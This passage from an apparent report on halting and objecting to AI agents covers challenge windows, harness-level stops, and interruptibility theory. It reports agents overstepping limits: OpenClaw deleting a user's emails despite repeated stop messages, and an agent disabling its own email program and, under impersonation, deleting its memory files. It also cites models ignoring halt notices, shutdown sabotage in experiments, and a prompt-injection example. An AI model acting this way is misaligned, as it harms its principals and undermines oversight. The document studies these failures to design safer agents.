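A challenge is expensive because it delays every pending withdrawal. Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion in October 2024. If everyone had wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum used this figure to set the deposit. An agent's designer can avoid much of this delay by letting an objection stop only the action it concerns.

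*Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* explains that designers chose seven days to give people time to organise a response if attackers took control of Ethereum and blocked challenges. They did not use a calculation like the one for the fence. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), they faced a trade-off because the period must be long enough for the honest claim to win, but no claim can be confirmed until it ends. Arbitrum One's actual period is 6 days and 8 hours. It fell short of seven days by accident, because the setting assumed that Ethereum adds a block every 13 seconds when it now takes 12, according to *Stage 1 update*, an announcement from the rollup-rating site L2BEAT. The site has since lowered the minimum for its Stage 1 rating from seven days to five.

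The window can be much shorter when programs do the monitoring. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for networks on which agents trade with one another, derives a one-hour window from the time an honest monitor needs to find and prove an error. The monitor takes up to five minutes to fetch the data, less than a minute to detect an error, less than a minute to build a proof, and less than five minutes to submit it. The total is about 12 minutes at worst, and the rest of the hour is a safety margin for outages.

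Proof that an action is valid can also justify a shorter wait. LeoDex's *Base Azul upgrade cuts withdrawal times to one day on mainnet* reports that Base, a rollup from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has cut its withdrawal time from seven days to one by requiring two different kinds of cryptographic proof that a transaction is valid. Similarly, a deed that clearly gives the fence to the block would give the manager a good reason to shorten the window.

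Optimistic systems have the same weakness of treating silence as evidence. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that they rely on at least one honest validator watching. If false claims are rare, each validator is tempted to save money by leaving the checking to others, and a week without a challenge may mean that nobody looked. The paper proposes randomly testing whether validators are paying attention. Asking neighbours to acknowledge a real demolition notice serves much the same purpose, without the false notices that random tests would require.

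Rollups also have the advantage that any competent stranger can find an error from public data, so one careful watcher protects everybody. Most agents lack this advantage because the evidence of an error may be private. In the fence example, it may be a receipt in the neighbour's drawer, where other watchers would not find it.

### Lido's adjustable delay

Lido lets opposition determine how long the window stays open. It pools ether, Ethereum's currency, for people who want to earn rewards by staking it (locking it up to help secure the network), and gives them a token called stETH that represents their stake. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido operates, so the people who make the decisions are not necessarily those who bear the consequences, as Lido's *Dual Governance 101* acknowledges. Withdrawals can take weeks or months when the queue is long, so a harmful change could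 take effect before stakers got out.

Under Lido's dual governance system, a decision that affects stakers waits three days after LDO holders approve it, and then one more. During that time, any staker can object by depositing stETH in an escrow, a program that holds the tokens. The amount deposited determines what happens next.

| Share of all stETH in the escrow | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
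| Less than 1% | It takes effect after the usual four days |
| From 1% to 10% | It waits for between 5 and 45 days, longer as opposition grows |
| More than 10% when the delay ends | No decision takes effect until the opponents have withdrawn from Lido |

The delay grows in proportion to the deposits, so opposition of 5.5% would delay the decision by about 25 days. During this time, LDO holders can cancel the decision, and stakers can take their tokens back if they are satisfied. If neither happens and opposition stays below 10%, stakers get up to three more days' notice that the delay is ending. The decision can then take effect during a five-hour interval, even if opposition is still above 1%.

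Above 10%, the system enters what Lido calls a "rage quit". The escrow withdraws the opponents' stakes, and the opponents must wait another 60 to 180 days for their ether. *Dual Governance*, a note by Lido's analysts, explains that this wait discourages people from triggering repeated rage quits to paralyse Lido.

Two research teams tested the thresholds before the launch. Both had to estimate how fast stakers would react, which is F(t). People who hold stETH in their own wallets can act quickly, but those who keep it with an exchange or a custodian must first withdraw it. One team's simulations suggested the first threshold should be between 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range, a small group could abuse the delay more easily, and above it, stakers often failed to reach the threshold in time. The other team concluded that the mechanism works mostly as intended against plainly malicious proposals,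 but was less certain about proposals whose consequences are unclear.

LDO holders adopted the system in June 2025, and it became active in July. Lido's report on that year, *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report*, describes the launch but mentions no vetoes. Lido argues that the mechanism can deter harmful decisions "without ever being triggered". That is plausible, but the absence of vetoes doesn't show whether it has deterred anyone.

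Attackers can target the delay itself. In July 2025 an anonymous researcher reported a flaw that would have let anyone prolong a rage quit, blocking both Lido's decisions and the opponents' withdrawals. Nobody exploited it, and *DG weakness reported through Immunefi* records that a fix is in place. A committee can also switch dual governance off in an emergency. The committee's power was due to expire in June 2026, but a proposal in *LIP-28 Dual Governance* would extend it by a year, partly because AI tools are finding more flaws in such software.

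Lido uses a simpler rule for routine business such as small grants. Only authorised committees can start a motion, which passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object, according to Lido's *Governance Stack*. Treating silence as approval is reasonable here because the decisions are minor, the committees work within set budgets, and LDO holders know the procedure.

For agents, the most useful part of Lido's design is the short initial delay that grows only when people object. Suppose an agent plans to shut off the water in a building of 40 flats. It could give a day's notice and wait longer if several residents objected, which would give the others time to consider whether they had a problem too. But a threshold number of objections would be dangerous as the only protection. One resident may need water for dialysis at home, and her objection should stop the work even if everyone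 in the other 39 flats is content. Lido can accept thresholds more easily because its stakers mostly risk money and can leave, whereas the neighbour can't move his garden.

### Cancellation windows between agents

When both sides of a deal use agents, they can agree in advance on a period for objecting. Reid and colleagues recommend this for high-value commitments in a report commissioned by the Australian government. They worry that agents may bargain deceptively, for instance by falsely claiming to have finished a job or by exploiting a flaw in the other side's agent. The contract or the platform's terms would set a cancellation period, name an arbitrator, and define what counts as evidence. A principal who found that the other side had tricked their agent could then contest the deal or unwind it before it became binding.

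Reid and colleagues concede that this works "only at human speed". If a buyer has 24 hours to cancel an order, the supplier's agent may meanwhile order materials, book a lorry and resell spare capacity, each through another agent. Cancelling the first deal would disrupt all the others. The supplier's agent could wait for the first window to close before ordering anything, but a chain of five deals with 24-hour windows would take five days. It would be quicker to make each later deal conditional on the first, so that all the windows run at once and the whole chain lapses if the buyer cancels.

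Principals also have to use the cancellation period to review agreements. Reid and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start to approve them automatically, and people could likewise start to ignore cancellation periods. If an agent makes 200 agreements a day, its principal will probably let nearly all of the periods expire without reading the agreements. Other agents could check the agreements first, as the monitors in *AGNT2* do, and alert a person only to suspicious ones, much as a bank holds a payment that looks like fraud.

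A cancellation period protects the parties to the agreement. The neighbour isn't one of them, but it could still help him indirectly. If the contractor's agent let the manager cancel for free until Wednesday evening, the manager would lose nothing by taking the neighbour's call.

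## Halting an agent in the middle of a task

Suppose the neighbour rings Mr Keane, the property manager, at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, and Mr Keane agrees to hold the removal while somebody checks who owns the fence. He can stop the agent in four ways, each of which leaves the job in a very different state.

Pausing one action holds it while the rest of the agent's work continues. The crew would wait, but the agent would keep arranging the boiler repair and answering the tenants' questions. Pausing the task stops all work on the fence but keeps a record of the agent's progress so it can resume later. Cancelling the task ends it for good, and somebody has to deal with whatever is outstanding, such as the booking and the deposit. Killing the process shuts down the program that runs the agent, with no chance to finish a step or tidy up.

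An objection should normally pause only the action it concerns, which also makes it easier for Mr Keane to agree quickly. The agent should not be able to lift the pause itself, because its file still lists the fence as belonging to the block. Killing the process is appropriate when an agent ignores milder halts or is doing damage faster than anyone can work out which of its actions are causing it.

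### How a stop can do harm

Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, and doing so is usually safe. But the steps halt at once, so pressing the button without cause can injure riders, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*.

A halt can also stop more than it needs to. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July. Similarly, if the software company can only switch Mr Keane's agent off altogether, an objection to the fence job will also hold up the boiler repair. To prevent this, the company has to build a way to halt individual jobs before anyone needs it.

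An agent stopped between two related steps, such as paying the deposit and recording the payment, may pay again when it restarts. Killing a program also may not stop what it was doing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, describes a program that, if killed at the wrong moment during start-up, leaves behind a running command and a lock, a marker that reserves a resource for one program at a time.

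Programmers limit this harm by choosing where an agent may stop. At a safe stopping point, every step the agent has started is either finished or reversed, and nobody comes to harm if the next step never happens. The agent can save a checkpoint there, which records the task's state, including what the agent has paid and promised. A checkpoint can be out of date by the time the agent resumes, so the agent should first check it against the contractor's calendar and the bank account. The agent should also give each payment a reference number and reuse that number if it retries the payment, so that the bank can recognise the repeat and refuse to pay twice.

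If a sequence can't simply stop where it is, the agent may be able to work backwards. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the standard method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn and give each step a compensating step, C1, C2, …, Cn, that counteracts it. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

T1, T2, …, Tn or T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

If the job doesn't finish, the system compensates for the steps it has completed, starting with the latest. A compensating step, such as a correction sent to tenants, may not restore the earlier state exactly.

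### Where the fence job can stop

Cancelling the fence job on Wednesday afternoon would mean calling off the crew, writing to the tenants, asking for the deposit back and ending the contract, in that order. To pause the job, the agent only has to postpone the crew and tell the tenants that the date may change. If it cancelled the job after every objection, Mr Keane could lose his contractor over a mistaken one.

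| When the halt comes | What is unfinished | How to stop safely |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the contractor accepts | An unanswered request | Withdraw the request |
| Monday, during the payment | The deposit may or may not have gone through | Wait for the bank's answer, record it, then stop |
| Tuesday, partway through the letters | Some tenants know about the work and others don't | Hold the remaining letters and tell the tenants who have had one that the date may change |
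| Wednesday, before 5 p.m. | The crew expects to come on Thursday | Change the date for free |
| Wednesday evening | The crew still expects to come | Call off the crew and pay the $150 fee |
| Thursday, after 8 a.m. | Some panels are down and others are loose | Secure the loose panels, close the gap with temporary fencing and keep the panels |

Once the removal is scheduled, killing the agent would not stop the crew, and it would remove the program best placed to cancel the job. The software company should therefore store a list of each agent's outstanding commitments separately from the agent, with the contractor's number and the terms for cancelling. A person could then call off the crew even if the agent had crashed.

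On Thursday, any order to halt has to reach the crew, who may not take instructions from a neighbour. Mr Keane should give the foreman a number to ring if anyone disputes the work, and ask him to stop as soon as a panel is secure and wait until someone answers.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, couldn't stop an agent that was deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, the same free software that ran MJ Rathbun. She had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

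Her real inbox was much larger. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that its size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began removing emails in bulk.

According to Willison's description of her screenshots, she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed its processes. The Daily Star says the agent had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database records only that it "attempted" to delete them.

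The lost instruction explains why the agent started, but not why it carried on after Yue had told it three times to stop. The screenshots don't show whether the model read those messages and continued, or whether the software held them back until the agent had finished. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer is weak evidence that the instruction had survived, because she had just repeated it in her question.

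OpenClaw may have had a working halt command that the Meta AI alignment director didn't find. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her the software itself responds to a plain "stop". She never sent that word alone. If the readers were right, doing so would have stopped the agent, but people in a hurry can't be expected to guess the exact wording. With a stop button on her phone, she wouldn't have needed to guess.

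Yue was the agent's principal and its operator, she was watching, and she could reach the computer. The neighbour has none of these advantages. If his only protection is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "stop if anyone objects", that sentence could be lost like hers, perhaps on the second day of a three-day job. A halt therefore has to work outside the text that the model reads and writes.

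### Stopping the program instead of asking the model

A language model produces text that requests an action, such as moving money or deleting a file. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action with a tool and returns the result to the model. The harness can therefore block any action the model requests.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking a model to stop with stopping it in the harness. The agent had to check a server's health by running several commands. After the first or second, the server sent a notice that the operation had been halted and that the agent should issue no further commands. Because the request came from the server instead of the user, it is the nearest thing in these experiments to an outsider's objection.

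Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, did not stop after the notice in any of the 40 trials. In half of the trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and the models never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation. The models acknowledged it every time but still finished the check, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the notice appeared in the output.

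Munirathinam then ran a similar task with six models. When the notice was only a request, the models stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. When the harness scanned each result for the notice and ended the run if it found one, all 120 runs stopped. That was expected, since the models had no chance to continue, but the harness also never stopped a run that had received no notice. The experiment was small and most of the models are now old, so today's models may comply with a request more or less often, but a halt in the harness doesn't depend on the model.

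*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* defines more exactly what such a halt should do. Once the harness accepts a stop, no tool may start and no new request may go to the model. Checking for a stop once per step takes little work but can let a tool start after the stop, so it is safer to check before every tool and every request. The stop must also reach any helper agents. It must withdraw open requests for approval too, or Mr Keane might halt the removal at 3 p.m. and then tap "yes" at 4 p.m. on an old prompt asking him to confirm the crew.

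After a stop, the harness should tell the model accurately what happened. The study describes a case where a stop closes an approval request and the model is told "denied, do not retry", though nobody had denied anything. In the fence job, that message could lead the agent to abandon the removal even after the deeds showed that the fence belonged to the block. An accurate message would be "on hold until the reviewer decides".

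A harness that obeys any halt notice it finds would be easy to abuse. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send one to manipulate an agent, and a rival contractor could hide one in an email. The neighbour's objection can instead bypass the model. Mr Keane, or a form on the software company's website that checks who is objecting, could put a hold on job MC-207, and the harness would then refuse any action the hold covers.

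### How agents cope with new instructions

If the plan changes during a pause, the agent also has to adapt to the new plan. Zou, Miao and colleagues released InterruptBench, a test of this ability, in April 2026 and describe it in *When Users Change Their Mind*. It has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. The user starts with an incomplete or incorrect request, then sends a message mid-task that adds a detail, corrects a mistake or drops a requirement. By default, the message arrives after 60% of the number of actions the agent took in an uninterrupted run.

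Of the six models the researchers tested, Claude Opus 4.5 did best after a message that added a detail, completing about 55% of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 did worst, completing about 23%. Without the message, Opus completed only 13%, so it clearly used the new information. It did most of its adapting within the first ten actions. The main comparison has no runs in which the agent had the full request from the start, so the 45% of tasks that Opus failed can't all be attributed to poor handling of interruptions. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for it anyway.

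In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. The agent didn't replace the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. An agent could make the same mistake with the fence by noting that the removal is on hold but leaving the crew booked in the contractor's calendar. To confirm a halt, the harness should check the booking rather than rely on the agent's report.

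These were models from late 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests a related skill in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its 97 analytical tasks have several stages, and the agent should stop if something a later stage depends on has failed. Astra stopped correctly in only 23% of these cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, the figure rose to 79%, but Astra also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82% to 67%. Even with this instruction, 12 of the 13 agents tested stopped correctly less than half the time.

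These results are another reason to have the harness enforce fixed rules for boundary work rather than rely on a general instruction to use good judgement about when to stop.

Neither benchmark tests how an agent handles an objection. In InterruptBench, every interruption comes from the user and helps the agent finish what the user wants. The user never asks the agent to stop. A useful extension would have a third party with conflicting interests dispute the task halfway through, and score whether the agent pauses the disputed action, continues the rest of the task and passes the objection to someone who can decide.

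### How often people interrupt agents

The best field data come from programming, where people often watch an agent as it works. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they pushed back after it had finished, usually to correct it or report a failure. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

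Anthropic's own figures from February 2026 are similar. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving each step. They seem to watch for trouble instead of routinely approving actions, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if they do keep watching.

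We can infer little from these rates about the fence case. The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted about 20 seconds, and the developers could see mistakes in their own code. Mr Keane won't watch his agent for three days, and the neighbour can't watch it at all. People correct agents ten times as often after the work as during it, which is worrying when nobody can undo the agent's actions.

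People may also fail to use a stop button that is right in front of them. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Anyone who receives a notice from an agent needs to know that they are allowed to object and that it is up to them to do so.

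### Training an agent to accept interruption

Even a reliable halt could have a bad effect on an agent that learns from experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so it loses the reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days. Another robot might learn to avoid the person.

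Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of its learning rule. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, then move their estimate of the action's value, Q(s, a), towards different targets:

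Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best available next action a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), taking the next action a′ that actually follows

Here γ discounts later rewards. If a person forces the next action, Sarsa uses the value of that action to update the value of going outside, while Q-learning still uses the value of the best next action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa is not but can be modified to be.

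Developers train language-model agents with other methods, so the proof doesn't apply to them, but the problem might. If the software company rewarded its agent for each finished job, the agent could learn that neighbours who are told late rarely object in time. If the company left halted jobs out of the score, the agent wouldn't learn from justified objections, which show that it should have checked the boundary. It would be better to score the agent on the reviewer's finding than on whether the job was halted, because removing the wrong fence would then count as a failure even if nobody stopped the crew.

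### The off-switch game with a neighbour

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot considers an action without knowing U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the expected value of U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

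A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person judges correctly, letting them decide is never worse on average than the other two options, and it is better if the action might either help or harm. The robot benefits from the switch because the person knows something it doesn't. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what the person wants, or if the person makes mistakes. In experiments, some models have still sabotaged or evaded a shutdown to finish a task, at rates that vary widely with the model and its instructions.

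In the game, the robot serves the interests of the person who holds the switch. Suppose instead that an action is worth 10 to the principal, and that it has a 0.7 probability of doing the neighbour no harm and a 0.3 probability of harming him by 40. The neighbour knows which case applies and objects only if the action would harm him.

If nobody can object, the expected total for both people is 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. If the neighbour can stop the action, the principal gets 10 in 70% of cases and nobody gains or loses in the rest, so the expected total is 7.

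| | Both people count | Only the principal counts |
|---|---|---|
| No objection allowed | −2 | 10 |
| Accurate objection allowed | 7 | 7 |

An agent that serves both people should welcome the objection because it raises the total by 9, but an agent that serves only the principal should prevent it because it would lower the principal's expected gain by 3. The second agent's uncertainty about the neighbour doesn't change this, since it is certain that the principal wants the fence down. So the argument for leaving the switch with the principal doesn't give this agent a reason to leave one with anyone else.

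The principal can do better by allowing objections even if he cares less about the neighbour than about himself. If he expects to bear a share w of the neighbour's loss, through liability or conscience, acting without objections is worth 10 − 12w to him, and he does better by allowing them once w exceeds a quarter. A manager who will probably have to pay for a wrongly demolished fence would meet that condition, but one whose victims seldom sue might not. Where the share is too low, a rule has to require the switch.

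The example also depends on the neighbour objecting only when he should. If he objected every time, the total would be 0, which is barely better than having no switch. If the action would leave him 5 worse off, he would have an honest reason to object even though the principal would gain 10. For both reasons, he should be able to pause the action but not veto it.

### Who has the legal power to stop an AI system

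Laws on stopping AI mostly give the power to the operator's side or to the state. The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to let the people assigned to oversee them interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the article doesn't define.

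In the United States, the proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, end or suspend users' access, and shut a system down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after incidents such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary would be asked to consider the risk that a stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

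The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. The company would also have to notify its operators and users where practicable. The bill gives people outside those groups no power to trigger a stop and no right to be notified of one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

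Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop had been possible, those involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority. The exact shares are uncertain because the models worked from public reports.

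In the fence job, the neighbour faces a physical harm and has no authority to stop it. Mr Keane and the software company can both stop the removal, but neither Article 14 nor the US bill would require them to do so for the neighbour. California's emergency responders can order a driverless car to move or stop. They are a rare example of outsiders with a legal power of this kind, and they hold it as public officials.

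## How an agent should treat an objection, and who decides

Suppose that instead of ringing Mr Keane, the neighbour emails the address the agent used for its letter to the tenants. At 1 p.m. on Wednesday, he writes that the fence is his and tells the agent to call off the crew. His email is a command from a stranger, which developers train agents not to obey.

A language model receives both its principal's instructions and everything else it reads as text, so an attacker can plant a command in an email or a web page and hope the model carries it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who pastes in an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's postscript contains a request for the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (social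 security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The assistant should write the summary and ask the user whether the postscript is genuine.

If an agent obeyed strangers, thieves could use it to steal. But if it gave strangers' messages no weight, it could have a neighbour's fence taken down even after he had emailed to object.

### What developers tell their models about outsiders

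Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the character and conduct it wants from them. The January 2026 version distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests it should only consider. Claude should treat instructions in an email as "information rather than as commands", but take into account that the email contains them. It should still care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

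On this view, the agent learns from the email that the neighbour claims the fence. An agent working for Mr Keane ought to tell him, because he would want to know. But the passage leaves Claude to judge how much weight to give the claim, and does not require it to pause or answer.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Anything the model reads through a tool, such as an incoming email, has no authority by default. The model shouldn't let such content change how it interprets higher-ranking instructions, even if the content makes a moral argument. Read strictly, this rule covers an affected person's objection, such as an email saying "you are about to destroy my property."

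The same text helps the neighbour indirectly by telling the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction, and to favour methods that disrupt non-users as little as possible. Mr Keane presumably wants only the block's own fence removed, so the email suggests that his instruction may be based on a mistake. This protects the neighbour if Mr Keane would stop once he knew the facts, but much less if he wouldn't care.

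OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. But OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the top level, which nobody can override, to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports that Claude Opus saw no practical difference, given what users could already do. For the neighbour, the move confirms that this restraint exists for the principal's benefit and that the principal can waive it. OpenAI's rules on harm and lawbreaking would still apply.

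Both companies therefore ask their models to consider outsiders' interests but give outsiders no authority. Most of the models that Munirathinam tested carried on after a server sent them an instruction to halt, and a developer could defend that as the correct way to treat untrusted text. These documents also describe only how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic concedes on its *Claude's Constitution* web page that Claude may not always behave that way.

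### Letting an objection slow an agent but not steer it

A workable compromise is to let an objection pause an action, narrow it, or send it to a reviewer, but never start, widen or redirect one. The neighbour could get the crew postponed or the job limited to the panels nobody disputes, but he could not get the agent to pay him, build him a new fence, or send the crew to a different address.

This limits what an attacker can gain. Someone who forges an objection can cause a few days' delay and perhaps a $150 rescheduling fee, but can't extract money or data. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic or an operator. Claude should be wary of them if they try to unlock behaviour that is normally off limits, but can be less wary if they ask for more caution, because it would accept that request from an ordinary user anyway. That reasoning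 doesn't quite extend to the neighbour, because he isn't a user and Mr Keane bears the delay and any fee. The principal or operator therefore has to decide beforehand which pauses a stranger can trigger.

Another reason to decide this beforehand is that pausing often requires the agent to act, for example by asking the contractor for a later date, which the neighbour cannot authorise. Mr Keane can authorise it with a standing instruction that if anyone next to a boundary job disputes it, the agent should postpone the crew by up to a week and tell him. The agent then uses the email only as information that the job is disputed, as both companies' rules require. OpenAI already wanted the agreed scope of a long task to define when the assistant must stop for clarification or approval, and an objection from an affected person could be one of those occasions.

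The harness can enforce the rule. A separate model with no tools reads the email and fills in a short form with the job number, what the sender disputes, the reason and any evidence. The harness accepts only three results from the form: hold the action, narrow it or refer it. The form has no field for other requests, such as one for the tenants' telephone numbers. Willison proposed a similar separation in 2023, between a model that reads untrusted text and one that can act. The sender can still lie in the email, so whoever reads the form must treat its entries as claims.

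Four kinds of objector put the rule under strain.

A person may ask for a correction. If the agent changed the ownership entry because the neighbour told it to, anyone could have a fence recorded as theirs by sending an email. The agent can instead mark the entry as disputed, so that no other job relies on it, and leave any change to Mr Keane. Requests to correct payment details are the most dangerous, and fraudsters have long used them. If someone writes that the contractor's account number is wrong and supplies a new one, the agent should hold the deposit while a person rings the contractor on the number already on file.

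A person may ask for data to be deleted, but deletion is a new action, is often irreversible, and may destroy evidence against the person asking. Restricting the data's use is a better first response. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their personal data can require the organisation to restrict its use while the organisation checks. The organisation keeps the data but can do little else with it. An agent could apply such a restriction in seconds and leave a human to decide about erasure within the month the law normally allows for a reply.

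An agent that decides for itself how to meet a stranger's request can go badly wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher asked an agent she did not own to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After she pressed it and twice approved what it called the "nuclear" option, it disabled its own email program. It did not properly check that the secret was gone, and its owner was left with an agent that had lost its email.

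A person may falsely claim authority. If someone claiming to be the council's building inspector orders the work to stop, the agent can postpone the crew without checking who they are, because it would do the same for a neighbour. But it should not send the "inspector" a list of tenants without checking. A forged message from Mr Keane, saying that the neighbour has withdrawn the objection and the crew can go ahead, would do more damage than a false order to stop, because it looks like routine news but restarts the work. The harness should require the same proof of identity for that message as for the original instruction.

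Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of impersonation on Discord, a chat service. A researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already refused suspicious requests, it compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused again. In a new private channel, it had no record of those suspicions and accepted the name. The impostor then got the agent to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access. Designers should therefore attach a hold to the job rather than to a conversation, because an impostor could otherwise escape it by starting a new conversation.

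An opponent in a negotiation may object just to get a better deal. Suppose the contractor's agent replies that $2,400 is unfair and that the talks must pause until Mr Keane offers more. The contractor doesn't need a power to pause the talks, because he can refuse the job. Mr Keane's agent can treat the complaint as bargaining and still be honest and considerate, as Anthropic asks. But if the contractor says that Mr Keane's agent invented a cheaper rival quote, a person should look into it, since the contractor may be about to accept a price because of a lie. He could also make that accusation falsely to gain time before a deadline. Allowing only one short pause per deal limits how much time he can gain this way.

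The rule works badly where stopping is dangerous. For example, an attacker could object to a security update to prevent an agent from installing it. The operator should exempt such actions from automatic pauses and send objections to them straight to a person. The rule is also inadequate when the harm has already begun. If an agent has shut off the water to a building where a resident needs it for home dialysis, a pause doesn't help her, because turning the water back on is a new action. The operator could authorise the agent in advance to undo its last step where that is safe, and should in any case provide an emergency number that a person answers.

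### The researcher who kept asking for more

Case Study 7 of the same experiment shows a different failure, in which an agent gave too much weight to an objection. Shapira and colleagues gave agents running on OpenClaw their own virtual machines, email accounts and memory files, and let them talk to people on Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One of the agents, Ash, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model. Ash's owner, Chris, was both its principal and its operator.

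After its first week of emailing people, Ash had published an account of it on Discord and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The account named six researchers in the laboratory without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the public channel that this felt like a violation of privacy. The complaint was fair, and Ash's first response was reasonable. Ash apologised, said it should have asked for consent, and offered to redact Alex's name or remove the whole list.

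Alex rejected the offer and asked to see the full document, which Ash provided. Alex then said Ash had to delete everything or it would keep violating people's privacy. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term memory file and daily logs. When Alex asked to inspect the memory file, Ash refused to show all of it but offered a record of what it had removed. Ash then offered to delete the entire file but withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying again. Finally, Alex told Ash to leave the server, and Ash agreed.

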